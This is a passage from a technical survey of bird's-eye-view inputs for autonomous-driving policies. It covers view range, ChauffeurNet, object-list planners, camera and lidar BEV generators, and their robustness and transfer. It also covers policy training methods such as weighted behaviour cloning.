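| Illustrative, car at centre | 192 | 1.0 | 96 m | 102 km/h |

These speeds apply to a stationary obstacle that the policy recognises as soon as it enters the image. Moving traffic leaves less time. Bansal and colleagues' image reaches 40 metres to each side, a distance that a car approaching a junction at 50 km/h covers in 2.9 seconds. They blame the limited range for their policy's difficulty with merging at T-junctions, and left highway driving out of the training data for the same reason.

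A coarser scale extends the view without adding pixels but makes small things hard to see. A pedestrian half a metre wide spans 2.5 pixels at 0.2 metres per pixel, one pixel at 0.5 and half a pixel at 1.0. Jaeger and colleagues compromised by using a coarser scale and a larger image than Roach. Covering the same area at Roach's scale would have taken 640 pixels per side, more than six times as many pixels in total as they used.

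Another way to see further ahead is to place the car near the bottom of the image, as Zhang and colleagues did, leaving only 8 metres behind it. But the rear and side views matter too. In *PlanT*, Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) trained planners on BEV images in CARLA by behaviour cloning. With 19.2 metres visible on each side and nothing behind, the driving score was 60.0. Widening the side view to 30 metres raised it to 70.7, and adding 30 metres behind the car raised it to 77.5. These gains are larger than the spread between repeated evaluations, and the rear view helped in situations such as lane changes.

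A larger view can also make learning harder. When Jaeger and colleagues replaced Roach's image with their own, which had a larger view, vehicle collisions fell by about a third, but the driving score dropped from 41 to 31 because the car completed much less of its routes. They also changed how the image showed the route, so the larger view may not be the main cause. With 30 times as much training and larger training batches, the policy scored 64.

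### Showing movement

In a single BEV image, a parked car and a moving car can look identical. Zhang and colleagues solve this by adding past frames, so that a moving car appears as a series of boxes. Each extra frame adds channels, and Roach's image has 15. Jaeger and colleagues instead draw faster vehicles brighter and add a line in front of each to show where it would go at constant speed. This saves memory, and they found no need for any other history of vehicles and pedestrians on the benchmarks they used.

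Speed is well worth including in some form. Without it, the score of Renz and colleagues' best image planner fell from 77.5 to 69.1. A simulator provides every speed exactly, but a BEV generator has to estimate it from several camera frames or from another sensor. If the estimate is wrong, the policy may pull out in front of a fast car that the image shows as slow.

The input can also include the history of traffic lights, which Antonelo and colleagues provide as three past frames. Including the history of the policy's own car is riskier, because the policy may simply continue what the car was doing. Gerstenecker and colleagues left out even the car's current speed after finding in early tests that including it made the driving worse.

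### Drawing the route

In *Diffusion-2BC*, policies tested without a drawn route took different turns on different drives. A policy that has to reach a destination needs more guidance, which most designs provide by drawing the planned route as a band along the road. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) instead supplies the route separately from the image, as a list of 15 points two metres apart that covers about 30 metres ahead.

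A detailed route can make the task too easy. CARLA's route planner specifies lanes as well as turns, and it changes lanes at fixed places regardless of traffic. Jaeger and colleagues noticed that their policy followed the drawn route even where the reward allowed another lane, and on highways it changed lanes into other cars. They suspect it had mostly learned to steer by the route and ignore the road and lane markings.

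To address this, they drew the route only inside junctions. The policy then learned to choose its own lane and had fewer of these collisions, but it sometimes took the wrong turn, and missed highway exits remained one of its two main failures after the longer training. Including less route information leaves the policy with more to learn but makes it less dependent on the route being correct. Dos Santos and colleagues identify the predicted route as the main point of failure in their tests.

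### ChauffeurNet and the editable picture

ChauffeurNet, which Bansal and colleagues developed at the self-driving company Waymo, is the fullest early example of a policy trained on BEV images from real driving. Its input covers 80 by 80 metres and has seven parts:

- a colour map of the road, with lanes, kerbs, crossings and stop signs
- traffic lights over the past second, shown by the shade of the lanes they control
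- speed limits, also shown by the shade of each lane
- the intended route
- the car's own outline
- the outlines of other road users over the past second
- a trail of the car's own positions over the past eight seconds

The road and speed limits came from a map made in advance. A perception system with cameras and lasers supplied the traffic lights and the other road users. The network used these images to predict ten future positions, 0.2 seconds apart, and a separate controller turned them into steering and acceleration.

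The policy learned from about 30 million examples of expert driving (26 million in the detailed account of the data), or about 60 days' worth. Trained with plain behaviour cloning, it managed simple tasks such as following a lane and stopping at a red light, but it would get stuck behind a parked car on a narrow street or drive into it. The BEV input left the policy with much less perception to do, so the failure shows that covariate shift remains a serious problem even when the input is clean and the dataset is very large.

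One cause was the trail of the car's past positions. An expert slows down before a stop sign, so the trail already shows braking in most examples where the right action is to brake more. A policy can learn to continue the braking without learning to respond to stop signs. When the policy drives by itself, the trail shows a steady speed, so the policy never starts to brake. Bansal and colleagues therefore removed the trail from half of the training examples, a technique they call past-motion dropout. In those examples, the policy had to use the rest of the image to predict when to brake.

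The training data also included driving mistakes that the experts had not made. The method takes a recorded stretch of driving and shifts the car's position at the midpoint by up to 0.5 metres along each axis and its heading by up to 60 degrees. It then fits a smooth path from the original start, through the shifted point, to the original end. The second half of this path leads back to the expert's route, so the policy can learn from it how to recover. The method discards paths that bend too sharply but keeps those on which the car hits another car or leaves the road. Perturbed examples count one tenth as much as real ones in training, so that the policy doesn't learn to swerve.

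BEV images make it practical to edit recorded driving scenes. To show the car half a metre to the left, a program redraws the same boxes and lanes from the new position. With camera recordings, it would have to work out what each camera would have seen from there, including surfaces hidden in the original. Developers can also delete a stop sign or add a parked car to create situations that nobody recorded. The edited scenes are still limited because other road users follow their recorded paths and don't react to the shifted car.

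Some of the perturbed paths lead into collisions, and imitating them would be harmful. Bansal and colleagues therefore added losses that penalise bad outcomes directly. For collisions, the loss is

(1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · O(x, y),

where the sum runs over all pixels of a W-by-H image. B is the predicted probability that the car will cover a pixel, and O is 1 if another road user will be there and 0 otherwise. The loss is therefore high wherever the predicted car overlaps something else. A similar loss penalises leaving the road, and another penalises straying from the intended path. The network also learns to predict the movement of other road users and the outline of the road. In the final version, half of the training examples use only these added losses and no imitation, which Bansal and colleagues call imitation dropout.

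They tested the parts in simulation, with 20 variants of each situation:

- **A parked car.** The final policy collided in 10% of the variants, and all the other versions collided in about half.
- **Starting off-centre before a bend.** The policy without perturbed examples never recovered. With them, every version recovered in at least half of the variants, and the two that put less weight on imitation always did.
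- **A slow car ahead.** The final policy did worse than a version that merely halved the weight of imitation. In two variants it tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

The variants differ mostly in starting speed and position, so they aren't 20 independent traffic situations. Still, going from no recoveries to at least ten is a large effect, and perturbation was the only change between those two versions.

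Bansal and colleagues also edited the image to check what the final policy responded to. They ran 20 scenarios with and without the stop sign, and another 20 with and without other vehicles. The policy behaved correctly every time, which is good evidence that it had learned to react to the stop signs and vehicles themselves. An open-loop test would have led them to choose the wrong policy, because the plain imitator predicted the expert's path more accurately than the final policy on 10,000 recorded examples, although it drove far worse.

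Finally, they replaced the planner of a real self-driving car with the trained policy. The policy handled turns and stop signs and drove for long periods without leaving its path. They provide videos but no counts of interventions or errors, so the drive shows that the approach can work on a real car but gives little evidence of how reliable it is. They concede that the policy was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. They also did not compare it with a policy trained on camera images, so their results can't show how much of its success came from the BEV.

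### Lists of objects

Most of a BEV image is empty or unchanging road. Renz and colleagues' planner, PlanT, takes a list of boxes as input instead of an image. Each vehicle within 30 metres is a box described by six numbers: two position coordinates, orientation, width, length and speed. Two more boxes mark the next stretch of the route, and a flag indicates a red light. A scene with 20 vehicles takes 22 × 6 = 132 numbers plus the flag, while Roach's image has 192 × 192 × 15 = 552,960 values. A transformer, a network that compares every item in its input with every other, turns the list into a path.

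To compare the formats fairly, Renz and colleagues drew the same boxes, speeds and route as an image and trained a convolutional network on it. This image planner scored 77.5 and PlanT scored 81.4, but PlanT's results varied by 6.5 points (one standard deviation) over three evaluations, so the difference may be chance. PlanT needed about half as much training data to reach the same score and took 11 milliseconds per decision instead of 29. But the speed advantage depends on the networks. Jaeger and colleagues later measured 18 milliseconds for their updated version of PlanT and 8 for their own small image policy, including the time to prepare the input. The image policy also scored two points higher.

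A list also makes it easy to check which vehicle a decision depended on. Renz and colleagues identified the most relevant vehicle in the scene for each planner, then let a rule-based expert drive while it could see only that vehicle. The expert kept 97% of its normal driving score with the vehicles identified for PlanT, 83% with those for the image planner and 29% with the nearest vehicle. They identified PlanT's vehicles from the network's internal weights and the image planner's by erasing one vehicle at a time, so this difference in method may explain part of the gap between the two planners.

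Lists are less suited to things without a clear outline, such as the shape of the road, and the computation a transformer needs grows with the square of the number of items. *PlanT 2.0* therefore combines the two formats. Gerstenecker and colleagues kept the list for road users, signs and lights, and added a small BEV image of the road and lane lines, covering 64 by 64 metres. They also extended the list to objects up to 100 metres ahead, because overtaking into the oncoming lane requires seeing far ahead. On one CARLA benchmark, the planner scored 92.4 with the road image and 93.3 without it, a difference well within the variation between training runs. They kept the image because they doubted that a planner could handle realistic traffic without seeing the road layout.

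Even an exact list does not guarantee transfer to a new town. On CARLA's validation routes in Town13, *PlanT 2.0* had a normalised driving score of 28.6 when trained on data that included the town and 13.4 when trained without it. The list and the map contain no textures, lighting or weather, so differences in appearance can't explain the drop. New road layouts and situations probably caused much of it, although leaving out Town13 also made the training data less varied.

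The scores above all come from exact simulator data. When Renz and colleagues ran PlanT on objects and a route estimated from camera and lidar data, its driving score fell from 81.4 to 57.7, still ten points above the best sensor-based system they tested. Perception errors explain only part of the drop, because the perception module also did not cover the area behind the car and reached only 16 metres to each side. Even with perfect data, removing the rear view lowered PlanT's score by 8.5 points.

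## Producing the bird's-eye view from cameras and lidar

A simulator can draw a BEV image from its records, but a real car has to estimate one from its sensors. A camera records the direction light comes from but not how far it has travelled, so any method that starts from camera images has to recover the distances.

### Projecting the image onto a flat road

The simplest method assumes that everything in the image lies on a flat road. If the camera sits at height h, points straight ahead and has a focal length of f pixels, a point on the road at distance d appears

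p = fh/d

pixels below the horizon, so its distance is

d = fh/p.

If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and is mounted 1.5 metres above the road, a lane marking that appears 50 pixels below the horizon is 1,000 × 1.5/50 = 30 metres away. A program can apply this formula to every pixel below the horizon and redraw the scene from above, a method called inverse perspective mapping.

The distance estimate depends heavily on the camera's angle. If the car brakes and its nose dips by half a degree, everything in the image moves up by about 8.7 pixels. The marking is then 41.3 pixels below the horizon line used in the formula, which gives a distance of about 36 metres. At 10 metres the same dip adds only 0.6 metres, because the error grows roughly with the square of the distance. The generator on the van in Madison also projected image labels onto the ground, but its BEV covered only 20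 by 20 metres, where such errors are fairly small.

Anything that rises above the road causes a bigger problem. A point at height z on an object at distance d appears f(h − z)/d pixels below the horizon, so the formula places it at

dh/(h − z).

For a car 20 metres away, the bottoms of the tyres appear in the right place. A bumper half a metre up appears at 30 metres, and a point one metre up appears at 60 metres. Points at or above the camera's height are at or above the horizon in the image, so they have no position on the ground. The car becomes a long streak pointing away from the camera, covering road that may be empty.

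Piñeiro Monteagudo (2026), in *Label-Efficient Bird's Eye View Perception from Monocular Cameras*, measured the error from projecting image labels onto flat ground, using nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore recorded with six cameras and a lidar. Labels projected from the front camera reached an IoU of 0.567 for road but only 0.057 for cars and 0.003 for pedestrians. *SynWoodScape* (2022), which presents a dataset of simulated fisheye images, also reports that this projection distorts objects and that a network trained directly on top-down labels gives significantly better results.

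A separate network can estimate the depth of every pixel, which removes the need to assume that the road is flat. In Piñeiro Monteagudo's comparison, this raised the IoU to 0.138 for cars and 0.035 for pedestrians, but lowered it to 0.508 for road. Depth locates only the surface facing the camera, so it gives the position of the back of a car but not the car's length. Distant road covers few pixels, which leave gaps when projected into the bird's-eye view. A good generator also has to learn what usually lies behind the visible surface.

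### Lift-Splat

A network often can't tell whether a car is 20 or 22 metres away. Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, designed a generator that keeps this uncertainty instead of committing to one distance. It works in five steps:

1. An image network processes each camera image separately. For each image location it outputs a feature vector c, which describes what is there, and a probability α for each distance from 4 to 45 metres, in steps of one metre.
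2. The "lift" step puts a copy of the vector at every distance along the line of sight, scaled by the probability of that distance. The copy at distance d is α(d)·c.
3. The camera's focal length, position and orientation turn each copy into a point in space relative to the car.
4. The "splat" step ignores height and adds up all the vectors that fall into the same cell of a ground grid. The grid has 200 by 200 cells, each half a metre wide.
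5. A second network reads the grid and outputs the probability that each cell contains, for example, a vehicle.

If the network assigns an image location on the back of a car probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for distances of 20, 21 and 22 metres, the three cells at those distances receive 0.7c, 0.2c and 0.1c. If the image doesn't indicate the distance, the network can spread c evenly along the line of sight, leaving the second network to infer the position from other evidence.

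Every step of Lift-Splat is differentiable, so training on errors in the final BEV also corrects the depth probabilities, and nobody has to label the distances. On nuScenes, Lift-Splat reached an IoU of 0.32 for cars, 0.73 for road and 0.20 for lane boundaries. A convolutional network of about the same size, without the geometric steps, reached 0.23, 0.69 and 0.17.

### Attention from grid cells to cameras

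Lift-Splat projects image features into the grid. *Cross-view Transformers for real-time Map-view Semantic Segmentation* (Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2022) works in the opposite direction, starting from a grid cell and collecting features from the parts of the images that match it. It does this with attention, which computes a weighted average whose weights depend on how well a query matches each key.

Each image location supplies a key. The camera's calibration gives the direction of the location's line of sight, a small network turns this direction into a vector δ, and the generator adds the image features φ. Each grid cell supplies a query, which is a learned vector c minus a vector τ that encodes the camera's position. The match between image location i and cell j is the cosine of the angle between the two:

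s(i, j) = cos(δᵢ + φᵢ, cⱼ − τ).

A softmax turns these matches into weights that add up to one, and the cell receives the weighted average of the image features. The generator never estimates depth explicitly. The grid starts with 25 by 25 cells, each four metres on a side. After two rounds of attention, first to coarse and then to finer image features, further layers enlarge the grid to 200 by 200 cells.

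On nuScenes, this generator scored 0.36 for vehicles, against 0.32 for Lift-Splat, and ran at 35 frames per second on one graphics card. Without the line-of-sight vectors, the score fell to 0.31. A version that learned one fixed vector per camera and received no calibration data still scored 0.34. Zhou and Krähenbühl explain that the cameras in this dataset hardly move relative to the car, so a network can memorise their positions. Such a network would have no way to detect that a camera had been moved.

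BEVFormer, a widely used generator that Piñeiro Monteagudo describes, combines attention with explicit projection. It places a column of points at preset heights above each grid cell and uses the camera calibration to find where each point appears in the images. It then gathers features from learned positions around those locations. It also applies attention to BEV features from earlier frames, which can help it track a car that has just gone behind a truck and estimate how fast objects are moving.

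### Adding lidar

A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, so its points can go straight into the grid. Philion and Fidler compared their camera generator with a network that read a single lidar scan. On nuScenes, the lidar network scored 0.40 for cars and the camera generator scored 0.32. On the Lyft Level 5 dataset, the scores were 0.75 and 0.43. The gap was especially large at night.

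Many systems use both sensors. BEVFusion, for example, builds one grid of features from the cameras and another from the lidar, stacks them and merges them with convolutions. Because the cells of the two grids line up, the network can combine what the camera shows at each location with the distance the lidar measured there.

*BEVal* (Diaz-Zapata, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared three levels of lidar use on nuScenes. Lift-Splat used only cameras, LAPT used lidar distances to place the camera features, and LAPT-PP added a separate grid of lidar features. Their respective IoU scores were 0.33, 0.47 and 0.53 for vehicles, 0.12, 0.23 and 0.34 for people, and 0.75, 0.77 and 0.79 for road. Lidar therefore helps a policy that has to avoid pedestrians much more than one that needs only the road.

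### The training loss and small objects

Most generators learn from labelled grids, which developers make by drawing 3D boxes and map data from above. For one channel, let yᵢ be 1 if cell i contains the object and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ be the predicted probability. A common loss is the weighted cross-entropy

L = −(1/N) Σ [w yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

where N is the number of cells and w is the extra weight on cells that contain the object. Philion and Fidler used w = 1 for vehicles and road, and w = 5 for lanes.

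Small objects contribute very little to this average. Diaz-Zapata and colleagues point out that a pedestrian covers only one or two cells on a grid of 40,000 half-metre cells. If a scene contains one pedestrian covering two cells, a network that assigns every cell the probability 2/40,000, regardless of the camera images, has an average loss of about 0.0005 with w = 1. If road fills a fifth of the grid, assigning every cell a probability of 1/5 gives an average loss of 0.50 in the road channel, roughly 900 times as much. A network that learns both channels can therefore reduce its total loss far more by improving its road predictions than by finding the pedestrian.

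Uncertainty about distance can then erase objects that the network did detect. Suppose it has found a pedestrian but can narrow the position down only to five cells in a row, each with a probability of 0.2. With w = 1, the loss is lowest when the network outputs exactly 0.2 in each cell. If the BEV image marks only cells above 0.5, it shows nobody. In general, if the true probability is q, the best output is

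wq/(wq + 1 − q).

For w = 5 this exceeds 0.5 whenever q is above 1/6, so all five cells are marked as pedestrian and the policy receives an image of a pedestrian 2.5 metres long. Without the weight, the pedestrian would be missing from the image. For driving, it is usually better to draw a pedestrian too long than to omit one, though this can make a car brake for someone who is safely on the pavement.

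Zhou and Krähenbühl use the focal loss, which multiplies each cell's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is now the probability given to the correct answer. With the common choice γ = 2, if the network gives an empty cell a 99% probability of being empty, that cell's loss shrinks to a ten-thousandth of its original value, so hard cells have more influence on training. But none of these losses can make up for a shortage of examples, and Diaz-Zapata and colleagues give the small number of people in the datasets as another reason for their low scores.

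### A generator in an unfamiliar town

Fog, a new road surface or a different windscreen affects a BEV-based policy only by causing errors in the generated images. Much of the transfer problem therefore moves to the generator, which has to work in the new setting.

Dos Santos, Antonelo and Couto (2025), in *An Initial Study of Bird's-Eye View Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this in CARLA. They trained Cross-View Transformers (CVT) on nine routes in Town01 and compared them with a U-Net, a convolutional network that received all the camera images stacked together. The generators also received the planned route as sparse points, because the camera images don't show where the car is supposed to go. hGAIL, an earlier system for CARLA, generates its BEV with an image-translation network instead. The table gives the IoU on a held-out route in Town01 and on ten routes in Town02, which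 was not used in training.

| Generator | Road | Planned route | Lane markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVT, four cameras, L1 loss | 0.97 → 0.91 | 0.86 → 0.78 | 0.43 → 0.32 |
| CVT, three cameras, L1 loss | 0.96 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.79 | 0.43 → 0.31 |
| CVT, four cameras, focal loss | 0.97 → 0.91 | 0.87 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.29 |
| U-Net, four cameras, focal loss | 0.91 → 0.70 | 0.78 → 0.59 | 0.70 → 0.40 |

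CVT kept most of its accuracy on the road, while the U-Net lost almost a quarter. The U-Net still drew lane markings better in both towns. Dos Santos and colleagues suggest that the U-Net reproduces familiar straight stretches well, and most of each route is straight. CVT's coarse starting grid may also make thin lines hard to draw. The team trained each network once, for 50 passes through the data, so the small differences between the CVT versions may be chance.

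Results at junctions are much worse than these averages. At one T-junction in Town02, the four-camera CVT with L1 loss reached 0.82 for road and 0.65 for the route, but only 0.04 for lane markings. A policy makes its most important decisions at junctions, which contribute few frames to the average.

The L1 loss in the table is the average absolute difference between the predicted and true values. It slightly outperformed the focal loss in the new town, but it could be a poor choice for pedestrians. If a cell contains an object with probability q, the expected loss for an output p is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is lowest at p = 0 whenever q is below one half. When a small object's position is so uncertain that every cell has q below one half, a blank channel therefore gives the lowest expected loss. The 2025 study avoided this problem by predicting only road, route and lane markings, and the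 same group's 2026 closed-loop test added the harder channels.

Changing towns in CARLA is a mild test for a generator too, because the cameras and the simulator's rendering stay the same.

### Bad weather and failed sensors

*RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that applies eight kinds of damage to camera images: too much light, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, reduced colours, failed cameras and lost frames. An extended version, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), covers 33 models, including some that segment maps. In both versions, models were more robust if they had pretrained image networks, did not use explicit depth, or used information from many earlier frames. The last two findings make sense, since fog that spoils a depth estimate also moves the object in the grid, and earlier frames can supply information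 missing from a damaged one.

Most of the newest tests measure detectors, which output 3D boxes, rather than generators, which draw BEV images. Many of these detectors first build a similar grid of latent BEV features, so their results are useful but indirect evidence about generators. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports the most complete set of results. The table gives mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 for how completely and accurately a detector finds objects. The weather rows show the most severe of five simulated levels.

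| Condition | Cameras only (DETR3D) | Lidar only (CenterPoint) | Both (BEVFusion) | Both, with Grace-BEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged data | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| Fog | 17.1 | 34.7 | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| Rain | 14.9 | 36.7 | 37.4 | 44.0 |
| Snow | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Night | 2.0 | 56.3 | 62.1 | 63.6 |
| No lidar data | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.8 |
| No camera images | 0.0 | – | 56.2 | 63.6 |

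Surprisingly, BEVFusion scores zero without lidar, even though all six of its cameras still work. Zhang, Wang and Zuo attribute this failure partly to the network having learned to depend on lidar, so that the empty lidar features distort the shared grid and overwhelm the usable camera features. The simulated snow damages the images and also adds false lidar points, and at its highest level no detector they tested scored above 2.6.

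Grace-BEV adds a second route from the cameras to the grid that doesn't use lidar. Its developers train this route alone first. A small network then uses the lidar features to set the mix of this route and the lidar-guided one, and another network adjusts the merged features cell by cell. During this later training, a quarter of the examples have no lidar data and another quarter have no images. Training BEVFusion with sensors removed at random, but without the new design, raised its score without lidar to only 12.1 and cut its score on undamaged data to 56.1.

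With Grace-BEV, BEVFusion scores 32.8 without lidar, almost the same as the camera route scored as a separate detector (32.6). It then performs like an ordinary camera system, which is about the best that could be expected of this design. A variant built on another detector scored 34.7. MEFormer, a larger detector with a different design, scored 41.0 in the same comparison.

Fusion systems now handle the loss of all cameras fairly well, as measured by mAP. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) describes a module that corrects the features after camera and lidar data are merged, and reports an mAP of 63.8 with no cameras, compared with 69.5 with all six. But mAP only scores bounding boxes, so it doesn't reflect that a car without cameras can't tell whether a traffic light is red.

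In a camera-only system, the effect of losing a camera depends on which one it is. In *Benchmarking Multi-View BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole and Fisheye Cameras* (2026), losing the left side camera roughly halved the mAP of all the detectors, while losing the front-left camera reduced the mAP of one of them, BEVDet, by only 3.7%. Zhou and Krähenbühl removed up to three cameras at random from their generator, and its IoU fell in proportion to the number removed, as one would expect if removing a camera affected only the area it covered.

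A generator can also fill in parts of the scene that the cameras don't show. When Philion and Fidler removed the front camera, Lift-Splat extended the lane and the road ahead of the car, and completed the body of a vehicle when only its corner was visible in another image. Such guesses are often right, but the BEV image given to the policy doesn't mark them as guesses. Randomly dropping one camera from every training example made Lift-Splat more robust to missing cameras, and also gave the best results when all six worked.

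Bird's-eye-view detectors are still not routinely robust to bad weather. *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (October 2026) finds that Fast-BEV, a detector fast enough to run on in-car computers, loses substantial accuracy in bad weather or with noisy images if it is trained only on clean data. The paper proposes training several deliberately different versions of the network and averaging their weights.

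### Moved cameras

The flat-road formula turned half a degree of pitch into an error of six metres. Learned generators are also sensitive to camera position. In *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, Klinghoffer and colleagues (2023) trained generators with one arrangement of cameras and found that small changes in a camera's pitch, yaw, height or forward position caused large drops in accuracy. For this analysis they used images from CARLA, where they could move the camera and keep everything else the same.

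They also tried transforming the training images to look as if the new cameras had taken them, but this recovered only 14.7% of the lost IoU on average. In *VS-Sim*, Turra, Simoncini and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem for dashboard cameras, which are installed in vehicles of many shapes, often by the customers themselves. They confirmed that a generator trained from a single viewpoint gets significantly worse when the viewpoint changes, and found that training on several viewpoints reduces this decline.

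Noise in the calibration data can have a similar benefit. Philion and Fidler trained one version of Lift-Splat with large random errors in the camera positions, and it performed well even when the calibration was badly wrong. When the calibration was nearly right, versions trained without noise did better because they could rely on the positions of the features. Such training would be more useful to a company that fits cameras to other people's vehicles than to a manufacturer whose cars all carry the same well-calibrated cameras.

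### A different city with different sensors

Moving to another city with another car changes the streets, the cameras and the lidar at the same time. Diaz-Zapata and colleagues trained their three generators on either nuScenes or Woven Planet (formerly the Lyft dataset), which comes from Palo Alto. The table gives the IoU on each dataset, first for a generator trained on the same dataset and then for one trained on the other.

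| Generator | Vehicles, nuScenes | Road, nuScenes | Vehicles, Woven Planet | Road, Woven Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Splat (cameras) | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.34 | 0.27 → 0.23 | 0.85 → 0.49 |
| LAPT (lidar distances) | 0.47 → 0.22 | 0.77 → 0.48 | 0.58 → 0.37 | 0.91 → 0.59 |
| LAPT-PP (lidar grid) | 0.53 → 0.10 | 0.79 → 0.40 | 0.71 → 0.14 | 0.93 → 0.36 |

Even the road, normally the easiest channel, lost between 35% and 61% of its IoU. The best CVT in CARLA had lost 6% in its new town. On nuScenes, the IoU for people fell to 0.03 or less with all three generators. If these figures are typical, a policy that transfers perfectly on ground-truth BEV images could still fail in a new city.

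LAPT-PP had the highest scores on familiar data and lost the most on unfamiliar data. Diaz-Zapata and colleagues attribute this drop to its heavy use of lidar features, which depend on the particular sensor. They had already thinned the Woven Planet scans to match the density of those in nuScenes, but this did not prevent the drop. A developer who chose a generator by its score on one dataset would have picked the one that transferred worst to vehicles.

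Some of the accuracy lost on road may come from the labels rather than the generators. nuScenes provides the road as map data, but for Woven Planet, Diaz-Zapata and colleagues had to extract it from a coloured map image. If the two methods draw the edge of the road differently, a correct prediction can lose points. That can't explain the loss on vehicles, whose labels come from 3D boxes in both datasets. Generators that predicted vehicles and road together usually lost a smaller share of their accuracy, but several of them had started from much lower scores.

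Built-in geometry helps a generator transfer to a new dataset, but accuracy still drops. When Philion and Fidler trained on nuScenes and tested on Lyft, Lift-Splat scored 0.21 for cars, about half the 0.43 it scored after training on Lyft. The plain convolutional network fell from 0.31 to 0.07, less than a quarter of its original score.

The most reliable remedy is to train on data from both places. When Diaz-Zapata and colleagues did this, their generators came close to their normal scores on both datasets, although LAPT-PP scored slightly lower. But the new data needs bird's-eye-view labels, which usually require lidar recordings and people to draw the boxes.

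Several methods try to reduce this burden. *BEV-Seg* (2020) splits the generator into separate stages. Networks in the first stage label the camera image and estimate its depth, and a network in the second completes the resulting top-down picture. *BEV-Seg* reports that this split makes adapting to new data simpler and more accurate. *SkyEye* (2023) learns much of its geometry from camera views instead of BEV labels. After training on one dataset, KITTI-360, it beat competing generators on Waymo's data by 5.6 percentage points of mean IoU.

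Piñeiro Monteagudo's RendBEV trains the generator without any BEV labels. The generator predicts a BEV from one frame of a video. For each pixel in nearby frames, a depth network estimates where the visible surface is, and RendBEV looks up the predicted label at that place in the BEV. It then compares the resulting labelled camera view with the output of an existing segmentation network and uses the differences to train the generator. A developer would need only ordinary video from the new city and the camera's position in each frame.

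With one front camera on nuScenes, this method reached an IoU of 0.62 for road, 0.23 for cars and 0.05 for pedestrians, compared with 0.57, 0.06 and 0.003 for flat-ground projection. It assumes that nothing moves between frames, which is often false for the objects that matter most. It also tends to merge groups of pedestrians or parked motorcycles into a single blob.

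## Training the policy on perfect, noisy or predicted images

All the generators described so far make mistakes, and some nearly erase pedestrians. A developer has to decide whether to expose the policy to such mistakes during training or only when it drives. Researchers have tried four procedures.

| Procedure | Images in training | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect images | Ground-truth BEV | The policy can work with any generator | No practice with errors |
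| Artificial noise | Ground-truth BEV with random changes | Cheap practice with errors | The noise may not resemble real errors |
| Frozen generator | Predicted BEV from a finished generator | Practice with that generator's errors | A new generator may require a new policy |
| Joint training | Predicted BEV from a generator that is still learning | The generator learns from situations the policy gets into | Needs the true BEV for every situation |

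Developers can also combine these procedures, as Huang and colleagues did for the van in Madison. None of the studies below compares all four with the same policy, generator and roads, so the evidence on which works best is indirect.

### Perfect images

Training on ground-truth BEV images is the simplest procedure, because a program can draw them before any generator exists. Testing the policy on these images also shows how well it could drive if perception were perfect. Dos Santos and colleagues trained a single policy this way to compare several generators. Policies trained separately for each generator would have differed for reasons unrelated to the images.

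Perfect images also allow very small experiments. In one part of *Diffusion-2BC*, the policies learned from about 1,900 pairs recorded on a single route. But behaviour cloning can still be unreliable with perfect images, as Antonelo and colleagues found with their 36 minutes of recorded driving. They trained a policy on eight of the ten recorded routes, with traffic lights but no other traffic. Besides the BEV, the policy received the car's speed and its own previous acceleration and steering.

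Their policy does not output a single action. For acceleration and for steering, it outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over a limited range. Training makes the expert's actions as probable as possible by minimising

−(1/N) Σ wᵢ [log f(accelerationᵢ) + log f(steeringᵢ)],

where f is the predicted probability density and wᵢ is the weight of example i. In plain behaviour cloning, every weight is 1.

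Most of the recording shows the car going straight at a steady speed. The rarest action is the brief, strong acceleration after a light turns green. A policy that never learns it has only a slightly higher average loss, but its car stays at the light. Antonelo and colleagues therefore gave rare actions more weight:

wᵢ = 1/ĝ(aᵢ), with ĝ(a) = (1/Nh) Σ K((a − aⱼ)/h).

The function ĝ estimates how common an action is. It places a bell curve K of width h on every recorded action aⱼ and sums the curves, so it is high where many recorded actions lie close together. Suppose a recording has 900 frames of steady driving and 10 of pulling away, and the actions within each group are equally spread out. Steady driving then has 90 times the density, so each frame of pulling away gets 90 times the weight, and the two groups have equal total weight.

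The table gives results for the training town, Town01, and then for Town02. Antonelo and colleagues trained each version four times.

| Driver | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Red lights run per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 81 → 34 | 83 → 53 | 0.39 → 3.08 |
| Weighted behaviour cloning | 100 → 98 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 0 |
| Expert program | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 0 |

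Plain cloning lost more than half of its score in Town02 even though a ground-truth BEV contains no unfamiliar textures or lighting, so removing differences in appearance was not enough for transfer. The weights accounted for the difference in transfer between the two policies here, but Antonelo and colleagues did not test either policy on predicted images.

Density weights can make a policy choose rare actions too often when the image leaves the right action unclear. If the expert brakes in 10% of the cases that look the same and drives on in the other 90%, a policy trained without weights learns those probabilities. If braking has a ninth of the density of driving on, the weights count each braking example nine times as much, and a policy that fits the weighted data perfectly brakes half of the time. This rarely matters with a perfect image, because the traffic-light channels show what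 to do. A policy trained with the same weights on blurry predicted images might often brake for no reason.

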